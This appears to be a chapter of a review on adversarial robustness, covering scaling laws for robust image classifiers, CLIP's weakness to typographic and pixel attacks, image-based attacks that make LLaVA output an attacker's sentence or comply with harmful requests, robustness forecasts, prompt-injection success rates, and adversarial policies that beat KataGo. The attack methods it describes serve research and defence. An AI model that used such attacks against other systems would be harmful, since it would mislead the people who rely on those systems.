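A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from the resources spent. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to find one for robust accuracy. The networks had between 36 million and 266 million parameters. The researchers also varied the loss, the length of training, the number of attack rounds, and whether to add a million generated images. Compute ranged over two orders of magnitude. They split this range into 19 bins, took the best network in each, and fitted

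$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86 \times C^{\,0.01}$$

where C is the training compute. The exponent is tiny. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.05, which would turn 60% into 63%. Taken literally, going from 60% to 90% would need more than 10¹⁷ times the compute. That figure is extremely rough, because the exponent has only one significant digit. If its true value were 0.015, which also rounds to about 0.01, the factor would be under 10¹².

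The formula is also a poor guide to the method's limits for other reasons. It has no ceiling, so with enough compute it would predict accuracy above 100%. The best network in the study reached only 60.1%, ten points below the result that Wang and colleagues published the same year. When Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt an earlier recipe that had reportedly scored 63.6%, they got 59.9% and couldn't explain the gap. The study does establish that a range of common recipes, with at most a million generated images, gained very little from extra compute. Its results suggested that extra data would help more.

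Bartoldson and colleagues allowed for both the amount and the quality of data. They made 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total. The runs behind the law used eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, and between 5 million and 100 million generated images, which the networks saw almost always only once. The images came from seven versions of three generators, some much more realistic than others. For perfectly realistic images, the fitted law is

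$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. L is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked images.

The first two terms of the loss, L, shrink as the network and the dataset grow. Halving both terms takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, and so about 370 times the compute. The last term is a constant, about 0.48 for perfect data, that scaling does not reduce. Bartoldson and colleagues found that accuracy under attack is close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, so even an infinite network trained on infinite perfect data would reach only about 90%. With images from one of the best generators they had, the constant rises to 0.56, which lowers the limit to about 84%.

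The law implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the record holder. Their best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and 93.7% on unaltered images.

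Scaling much further would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people on this test would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is hundreds of millions of times what their best network needed, and would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude could easily be wrong. The ceiling is also sensitive to the choice of formula. Another formula they fitted to the same experiments has a constant of 0.52, which by the same conversion puts the ceiling at about 87%.

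Both teams concluded that scale alone won't solve even this small problem. But their evidence is about how one method improves with scale, and a better method could follow a different scaling law. Researchers were still looking for one in 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training works better when the classifier also learns to match a diffusion model's internal representations, and that this adds to the benefit of training on images the model generates.

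### Why people also stop near 90%

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. The three got about 64% right on average, some 25 points worse than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%. On the same assumption, GPT-4, which labelled the same 2,629 images, would have reached 85.3%.

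The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that the attack had left no recognisable trace of the original object. In some, the object had become a blur. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image look like another class. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and shifting every pixel by 3% is sometimes enough to make a horse look like something else. These images violate the threat model's assumption that permitted changes never alter the right answer.

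So a perfect score on this test wouldn't be desirable. The invalid images explain why nobody reaches 100%, but not why the network does worse than people. Without them, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%, so the gap stays at 17 points.

The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human score is probably partly luck. The human score comes from three colleagues labelling images made to fool one particular network, and the predicted ceiling changes by several points depending on the formula used. The comparison also favours people, because nobody searched for the image changes that would most confuse the three colleagues.

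### Protection against other changes

All the CIFAR-10 scores above are for attackers who may shift every pixel value slightly. An attacker with different limits may do much better.

Some protection carries over to attacks that differ from those used in training. The networks of Mądry and colleagues resisted smaller changes at least as well as the ones they had trained on. Their MNIST network also remained considerably resistant when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of to each pixel. But its accuracy dropped sharply once the change per pixel went slightly beyond the training limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had reported networks that were robust only to the exact attack size used in training.

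Training against several kinds of change at once is possible, but gains against one kind may come at the expense of another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studied these trade-offs in theory and in experiments. According to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks faced two kinds of attack. One could shift every pixel value by up to 4/255, and the other could distribute a total change of 2000/255 (about 7.8) across the image in any way.

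These budgets allow very different attacks. Shifting all 3,072 values by 4/255 changes the image by a total of about 48, far more than the second attacker is allowed, but the second attacker can change seven values from black to white. A network that has learned to ignore a faint pattern across the whole image hasn't necessarily learned to ignore a few drastically altered pixels. Robustness to both attacks is also harder to measure. The same follow-up paper notes that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from several random points, so the true robust accuracy of their networks could be lower than they reported.

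The best published scores usually come from networks trained against one kind of change to the image. Wang and colleagues trained the network that scored 70.7% in the standard test only against small shifts to every pixel. They trained a separate network to reach 84.9% on CIFAR-10 against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 128/255.

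## Natural robustness gains since 2020 and why they mislead

Even without an attacker, image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs often fail on pictures from a new camera, pictures with unfamiliar backgrounds, or pencil sketches. These are examples of natural distribution shift, a change in the data that nobody designed to cause errors. Larger models and more varied training data have greatly reduced these failures. Researchers call this improvement "robustness", the same word they use for resistance to attack, so readers can mistake it for progress against attackers. OpenAI's image model CLIP, which made some of the largest gains, still fails almost completely under attack.

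### Effective robustness

A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted images too, so a high score on them may only reflect general accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted images, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on both, but its accuracy drops 14 points on the shifted images, while the first model's drops five.

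To separate accuracy from robustness, they tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and fitted a curve β to the 78 with standard training. The curve gives the accuracy on shifted images that one would expect from a model's accuracy on the standard test. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and expected scores:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\right)$$

A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy expected of a standard classifier that does equally well on the standard test. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that NoisyStudent, a classifier trained on a Google collection of 300 million images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet and 80.2% on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in much the same way. Taori and colleagues put its effective robustness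 at 1.1 points, so a standard classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would have scored about 79.1% on ImageNetV2. Nearly all of NoisyStudent's high score on the new images therefore comes from being a better classifier in general.

Training on more diverse data was the only method that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, but it didn't always work. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

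Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that the two accuracies often follow a simple relation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the shift. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as one from 50% to 51%. For 219 ImageNet classifiers tested on ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. In tests on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

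For shifts like these, the claim that scale brings robustness is largely right, because whatever raises ordinary accuracy also raises accuracy on the shifted data. But this relation doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on samples from a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data and irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

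### CLIP on shifted images

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match, so it needs no training on ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy Radford and colleagues reported before and after they fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's output using ImageNet's training images.

| Test set | NoisyStudent | CLIP | CLIP adapted to ImageNet |
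|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 80.2% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that another network got wrong) | 84.9% | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet-R (cartoons, statues and other renditions) | 74.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 68.5% | 72.3% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 47.6% | 60.2% | 57.4% |

CLIP was twelve points behind NoisyStudent on ImageNet but well ahead on renditions and sketches. (Scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because some sets have fewer classes.) Radford and colleagues estimated that CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shift.

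Adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by nine points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted sets. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern in larger models of the same kind. These models extended CLIP's gains in effective robustness, but further training on labelled ImageNet images raised their ImageNet accuracy far more than their accuracy on the shifted sets. CLIP's advantage under natural shift therefore can't come from ImageNet accuracy alone. The model's large and varied training data is a plausible source, though Radford and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

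### CLIP under attack

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied what individual neurons in CLIP respond to. One responded both to pictures of piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. The researchers could use this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank (OpenAI, *multimodal neurons*). Photographs of handwritten words often fooled the model too, so this kind of attack needs only pen and paper.

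These typographic attacks exploit CLIP's ability to recognise a spider in a photograph, a drawing or the written word. That ability helps explain why CLIP copes with cartoons and sketches, but it also lets a written word override the object in the picture. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP's accuracy on images with misleading text was on average 34.74 points lower than that of standard classifiers. CLIP was also more vulnerable than those classifiers to conventional attacks on CIFAR-10.

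Small pixel changes do even more damage. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) showed that changes too small to see could sharply reduce CLIP's accuracy, and that training against attacks could restore much of it. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) measured both kinds of robustness on one version of CLIP. The attacker had full access to the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

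They also retrained the encoder to give nearly the same output for an attacked image as the original encoder gave for the unaltered one. For an image x, the training loss was

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \left\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

where φ is the new encoder, φ_Org the original, z the attacked image and ε the largest permitted shift per pixel value. This is adversarial training without labels. The last row of the table averages the 13 test sets other than ImageNet, including the renditions and sketches.

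| Test set | Original CLIP, unaltered | Original CLIP, attacked | Retrained CLIP, unaltered | Retrained CLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 0.0% | 74.2% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9% | 0.0% | 85.5% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 59.6% | 0.1% | 59.7% | 38.3% |
| Average of 13 sets | 73.1% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 43.1% |

The original CLIP was right on 87.9% of cartoons, statues and other renditions, but on none of them after an attacker made changes that people can't see. Retraining it to resist such attacks took only about 0.2% of the compute of its original training. This is good evidence for dedicated methods, since a little training aimed at attacks produced robustness that 400 million ordinary examples had not. However, the retraining also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, for example from 62.6% to 25.4% on satellite images. The retrained model's scores under attack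 may also be too high, because the test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

Researchers were still working on adversarial robustness in October 2026. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes several methods that train models like CLIP against attacks while trying to preserve what they have already learned, and proposes another. None of these methods relies on larger models becoming robust without such training.

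### Sampling errors and selecting them

If a model mislabels 12% of the sketches in a test set, it has about a 12% chance of mislabeling a new sketch of the same kind. But an attacker searches for errors, so even a rare one matters if the attacker can find it.

If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down by at most two brightness steps, the image has 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, possible versions. If a model mislabeled only one version in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, nobody would ever find an error by testing random versions, but there would still be about 10¹¹⁴⁷ errors for an attacker to find.

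High accuracy on unaltered images does not guarantee any accuracy under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues found that the original CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 31.8% on aircraft models to 99.3% on an easy set of everyday objects, but never exceeded 0.1% under attack.

ImageNet-A is a set of ordinary photographs chosen because ResNet-50, an older network, got them wrong. The "A" suggests an adversary, which makes it easier to mistake a high score for robustness to attack. CLIP scores 77.2% on this set, so it avoids many of ResNet-50's mistakes. But nobody searched for CLIP's own mistakes, so the score is weak evidence of how CLIP would fare against an attacker.

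A weak attack can make CLIP look robust, as it can with earlier classifiers. In a quick experiment with a one-step attack, *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) found CLIP more robust than XCiT-L12, a network chosen from a leaderboard of robust models. The attacks that reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero used 100 steps each.

Conversely, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts. One exception was a video test that scored a classifier on its worst answer among neighbouring frames that look alike to people. Networks trained against attacks beat the trend by 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another. This fits the distinction between sampling and selecting, because choosing the worst frame is a small search for errors. But adversarial training also made the networks less accurate overall,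 and on average they did worse on these frames than comparable networks without it.

### When fewer errors make attacks harder

An attacker still has to find an error, which can be harder when errors are rare. If only a tenth as many guesses work, an attacker who can only guess needs ten times as many attempts on average. Better average performance can therefore protect a system from attackers who can't see inside it, have few attempts and don't learn from their failures.

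*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares machine-learning systems with ordinary software. Major operating systems almost certainly still contain serious flaws, but most attackers can't find them. FAR.AI's researchers acknowledged that greater capability often improves robustness and that work on defences had made image classifiers harder to attack, but in 2023 they still considered machine-learning systems far easier to exploit than mature software.

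The protection is much weaker when attackers can follow the gradient, because they no longer have to find an error by chance. Schlarmann and colleagues also attacked LLaVA, an open model that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, to try to make it output an exact sentence of their choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With 10,000 steps, the attack succeeded in all 150 trials, even though no pixel value changed by more than 2/255. It was much less successful with 500 steps.

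An attacker may also be able to reuse an attack on other models. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to confuse OpenFlamingo, which uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model. The images also reduced LLaVA's score for describing pictures from about 115 to 25.5, although the researchers had not used LLaVA to make them. If many products share a component, an attacker may need to find only one error to attack them all.

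A lower error rate is useful protection only if it makes an attack take more resources than the attacker is willing to spend. That depends on the attacker's access and budget, so researchers have to measure the protection by attacking the system.

### The same mistake with language models

A new language model may invent fewer facts, misunderstand fewer questions and refuse fewer harmless requests. These improvements are real, but they are all measured in ordinary use. The rate of wrongful refusals is an especially poor guide to security, because a developer can lower it by making the model refuse less often overall, which may also make jailbreaks easier.

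The experiments on LLaVA measured accidental mistakes and resistance to attack in the same system. With the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA scored 84.5 out of 100 on a test of whether it avoids reporting objects that aren't in a picture. With an encoder trained against attacks of up to 4/255, it scored 76.3. The original encoder looks better if you judge by accidental mistakes alone, but under attack LLaVA produced the attacker's sentence every time with that encoder and never with the retrained one.

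Tests with unaltered images were just as misleading about jailbreaks. Schlarmann and colleagues gave both versions 40 harmful requests along with an unaltered image. The original version complied with 12 and the retrained one with 13, so the two looked about equally safe. When the attacker could shift each pixel value by up to 64/255, the original complied with 36 and the retrained version with 23. The sample is small, and Schlarmann and colleagues warn that a better attack might work better against the retrained version. The test also covered only attacks through images, and a robust image encoder does nothing to stop a jailbreak written in text.

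## Forecasts of robustness since 2021 and how they turned out

If robustness were a by-product of general progress in AI, it should improve as capabilities do, and people who follow AI closely should be able to predict both. Dated forecasts are a good record of what people expected because nobody can adjust them afterwards to fit the results. Few cover robustness, and the most useful comes from a contest that began in 2021.

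### A contest with one robustness benchmark

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group set up the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Contestants predicted the best score anyone would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other three measured capability on competition mathematics problems (MATH), multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level (MMLU), and video classification (Something Something v2).

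The table compares the combined forecasts for June 2022 with the results. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1−p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. This makes it easier to compare errors between a benchmark with scores near 10% and one with scores near 70%.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | No |
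| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.45 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | Yes |

Progress fell short of the forecast only on the robustness benchmark. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly.

But the shortfall was small. The network that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 scored 70.7%, just above the forecast for June 2022, so the contestants were six to eighteen months too early. Their error on MATH was far larger. They expected the best score to reach 52% in 2025, but it had already reached 50.3% in 2022.

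The contrast is also partly due to luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model specialised in mathematics, and its developers released the result on the day the question closed. If they had released it a day later, the best score on MATH at closing would have been about 7%, below the forecast of 12.7%. Progress on MATH, like progress on robustness, would then have been slower than expected.

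Flaws in the contest may explain some of the errors. The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a contestant's distribution could be, which made some intervals too narrow. But the MATH result was a real surprise even allowing for these flaws. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the width of their distribution. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

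A single resolved forecast on robustness is weak evidence that forecasters are biased, because results fall below even unbiased forecasters' median estimate half the time. If forecasters are equally likely to be unbiased or too optimistic about robustness, and results fall below optimistic forecasters' median 80% of the time, one low result raises the probability that they are too optimistic from 50% to 62%. The contest's questions for later years add less evidence than their number suggests, because the record on a benchmark carries over from one year to the next. By comparison, when Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed AI forecasts it had commissioned from the website Metaculus, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

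### Fast and slow benchmarks

The gap between robustness and capability may reflect the age of the benchmarks, since the robustness benchmark was old and the capability benchmarks were new. Eli Lifland, who finished 70th of 146 forecasters in the contest's 2022 round, also badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In *Personal forecasting retrospective: 2020–2022*, Lifland (2022) gives two reasons for both errors. He underestimated how many easy improvements were available once GPT-3 had drawn people to language models, and he gave too little weight to how often scores on new language benchmarks rise quickly. On SuperGLUE, an earlier test of language understanding, models passed the human score in about a year and a half.

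By 2021, researchers had been competing for years to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they had probably already found many of the easy improvements. A slow year on such a benchmark doesn't show that robustness is harder to improve than mathematical ability was at the same stage.

Forecasters also got better at predicting capability. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reviewed the next round of results for MATH and MMLU, which he considered the most notable of the four benchmarks. The best scores had risen to 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These were close to the middle of the forecast distributions he had published a year earlier, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters, who had updated their predictions in 2022, were again far too low on MMLU.

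By 2025, some forecasts of capability were too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress with actual events. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. In log-odds, this error is almost four times as large as the one on robustness in 2022. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, expected a score of 88% on the same benchmark by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81%.

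Performance on a benchmark can fall short of a forecast for reasons unrelated to robustness. Showing that people systematically overestimate progress in robustness would require many more forecasts, on both robustness and capability benchmarks of similar age and popularity.

### Extending a trend

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The scores below are for the standard CIFAR-10 test.

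| Year | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.5% |
| 2022 (June) | Best score when the contest question closed | 66.6% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% |

The simplest forecast extends a straight line through the scores for 2017 and 2019. The line rises by almost eight points a year, which gives 83% for 2022 and an impossible 106% for 2025, but progress slowed well before 2025.

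A forecaster can avoid impossible scores by drawing the line in log-odds and converting the result back to a percentage. But this still assumes that accuracy can approach 100%. If some attacked images are no longer recognisable, as Bartoldson and colleagues found, the ceiling is lower. With a ceiling c, the forecaster draws the line through

$$\ln\frac{p}{c-p}$$

where p is robust accuracy. The next table applies all three methods to the scores for 2019 and 2024, with c set to 90%, roughly the limit that their scaling law implies. It is meant to illustrate the methods, since nobody should base a serious forecast on two points.

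| Method | 2022 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 68.0% | 90.7% | 119.1% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 68.4% | 85.9% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds with a 90% ceiling | 68.7% | 83.3% | 88.7% |

The three methods differ by less than a point for 2022, so scores from that period barely help in choosing between them. By 2030 they differ by more than seven points. The 2030 forecast therefore depends more on the choice of curve than on the data, and that choice has to be based on an understanding of what limits the score.

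Even a curve with the right ceiling can fail if the rate of progress changes along the way. A broken power law, the form that Caballero and colleagues proposed for scaling laws in 2022, allows for such changes. With one break, it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here y is a measure of error, x is the amount of compute, data or parameters, and a is the error that remains however large x becomes. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the reducible error shrinks as a power of x with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. If the change is sharp, experiments with x well below d give almost no information about c₁, so a curve that fits every existing result can still badly mispredict the error of larger systems.

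Scaling laws also don't predict dates by themselves. They give the error for a given amount of data or compute, so the forecaster must separately predict when somebody will devote that much to robustness.

### Why robustness scores are harder to extrapolate

In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* proposed comparing the trends in robust and ordinary accuracy. The gap between them will widen if robust accuracy improves more slowly, but may eventually close if it improves faster.

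Whether robustness is catching up with ordinary accuracy can depend on how you measure improvement. The network of Carmon and colleagues scored 89.7% on unaltered images and 59.5% under attack. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained five years later scored 93.7% and 73.7%. Robustness seems to be catching up if you compare gains in accuracy, which were 14 points under attack and four on unaltered images. If you compare error rates instead, robustness was falling slightly behind, because the error rate fell by 35% under attack and by 39% on unaltered images.

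A defence's robust accuracy can fall when someone writes a better attack, as happened to almost every defence that Croce and Hein tested, whereas a score on MATH stays valid when someone builds a better model. A forecaster who extended the trend in the original robustness scores would have started from numbers that were too high. Record scores are especially suspect, since a defence may rank first partly because the attacks happened to test it poorly.

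Progress also depends on how many people work on a problem and what they can borrow from other fields. Steinhardt tried to account for this in his second forecast for MATH by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating the gain from each. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and by his count the actual gain was about 18. He had identified most of the sources but forgot that newer models would train on more data.

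Forecasting robust accuracy in 2022 would have required predicting progress in image generators, because Wang and colleagues owed much of their gain to a better generator. Past robustness scores contain no information about that progress. This gives some support to the view that general progress improves robustness, although the generated images helped because the researchers trained their network against attacks on them.

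### FAR.AI's odds

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also contains a much broader forecast. In March 2023, FAR.AI's researchers gave subjective odds on when someone will solve adversarial robustness relative to the arrival of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy).

| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
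| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

They deliberately set a low bar, counting the problem as solved if nobody could, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Attackers might still trick a system into permanently giving them 10% more resources in a trade, or temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as no lasting harm followed and they eventually ran out of such tricks. By this definition, the problem could be solved even if a classifier failed the CIFAR-10 test badly. They still thought there was an 80% chance that it would remain unsolved when transformative AI arrived.

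They hoped an early solution would come from an unexpected algorithmic insight or from robustness improving gradually alongside capability. They noted that pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, makes image classifiers more robust, but the field had made limited progress in almost a decade. They considered a solution within the next ten years unlikely, so the odds of having one before transformative AI depend heavily on when one expects transformative AI to arrive.

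The 45% for a later solution relies mostly on an increase in effort. Once much of the world economy depends on vulnerable AI systems, spending on robustness could match today's spending on all information security, and AI systems could do some of the research. Attackers would benefit from the same technology, but the researchers think defenders might still win because of the history of cryptography. For decades, people kept breaking one another's ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, has so far withstood intense scrutiny.

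However, cryptography may be a poor guide to machine learning because a cipher has a precise specification, while the correct response to an arbitrary request often depends on human judgement. In a related point, FAR.AI's researchers noted that perfect play is possible in tic-tac-toe but much harder to match in open-ended settings.

The case for expecting AI never to become robust is that progress in machine learning tends to improve attacks along with defences, so the balance between them may stay roughly constant. Intelligence hasn't made people immune to manipulation, since some cult members have given up their possessions, freedom and even their lives.

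These probabilities are useful as a record of what one informed group believed, but they are nearly impossible to score. If transformative AI arrives and robustness is still unsolved, that rules out only the first outcome, which the group had given only a 20% chance. The "never" outcome can't be confirmed at any date. Good short-term forecasters may not help much either. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) lists their imperfect fit for long-term questions among the method's difficulties.

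### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

None of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest tested a language model under attack. Forecasts specific enough to score are even scarcer for jailbreaks and prompt injection than for image classifiers, and predictions that models will become "hard to jailbreak" are too vague to count.

Part of the difficulty is writing a question with a clear answer. Suppose someone had predicted that strong prompt injections would succeed less than 10% of the time against the best model of late 2025. The prediction would have been right for a single attempt and badly wrong for ten, judging by Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. A usable question would have to specify the number of attempts, the list of requests, the criterion for success and the attacker's budget.

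A forecasting question about robustness would also have to specify whether the attacks may change. FAR.AI's researchers expected the systems of 2040 to resist attacks from the 2020s, but thought it very plausible that newer attacks would still work. Robustness to a fixed set of attacks would probably improve steadily as developers learned to block them. Testing against the best attack anyone can find would give a better measure of security, but the result would depend partly on how many skilled people were trying.

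## Superhuman Go programs and their defences since 2022

The capability-deficit argument is much harder to apply to Go programs than to image classifiers, because the best Go programs play far above human level. A defender of the argument can say that image classifiers fail under attack because they still don't see as well as people do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Most earlier attacks of this kind had targeted simulated robots that performed worse than people, so a lack of skill could have explained why those attacks worked.

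### Why Go looked like a hard target

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in succession.

Go is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so every opponent is already an adversary. KataGo learns by self-play, training on games against itself. Any weakness that is easy to exploit should lose it games during training and then disappear. In theory, idealised self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

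*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons. An attacker can only make legal moves, which leaves far fewer options than changing thousands of pixels. Go also lacks the built-in conflict between ordinary and worst-case performance that Tsipras and colleagues described, since a perfect player would do well against everyone.

KataGo also checks its moves before playing them. Its neural network has two main outputs: a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo uses both to explore a tree of possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At a position x where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move to whichever next position c has the highest score:

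$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here V̄(c) is the average value of the positions explored from c onwards, π(c) is the policy's probability for the move, S is the number of positions explored so far from a given point, and α is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well, and the second is larger for promising moves that the search has barely explored. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves that are worst for KataGo. Each trip down the tree, called a "visit", adds one position, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits.

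Wang and colleagues mainly attacked a network from June 2022, which they call Latest. They estimated that it plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put its rating more than 600 points above the best human player's, which implies that it would win about 97% of games against that player.

### Training against a frozen copy

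The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they couldn't see its weights or use its gradients. They trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The adversary also used tree search, except that on KataGo's turns in the search it took the move from KataGo's own policy. This simulates KataGo as if it played without search, which takes little compute but underestimates KataGo's strength.

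The adversary's network started with random weights and needed about 1/48 as much compute to run as KataGo's. It would have lost almost every game against Latest, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a stronger version. Once it could beat Latest playing without search, they gradually increased Latest's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

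Wang and colleagues wanted to expose a specific weakness in KataGo, which a program that simply played better Go would not do. They therefore looked for a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and weak human players beat the adversary. They found one. A Go novice on the team defeated the adversary, which ranked at about a novice's level in more than 2,300 games on a public server.

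### The pass attack

The first adversary beat KataGo's Latest network in 99.9% of games when Latest played without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre chip, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner of the board and scattered a few stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

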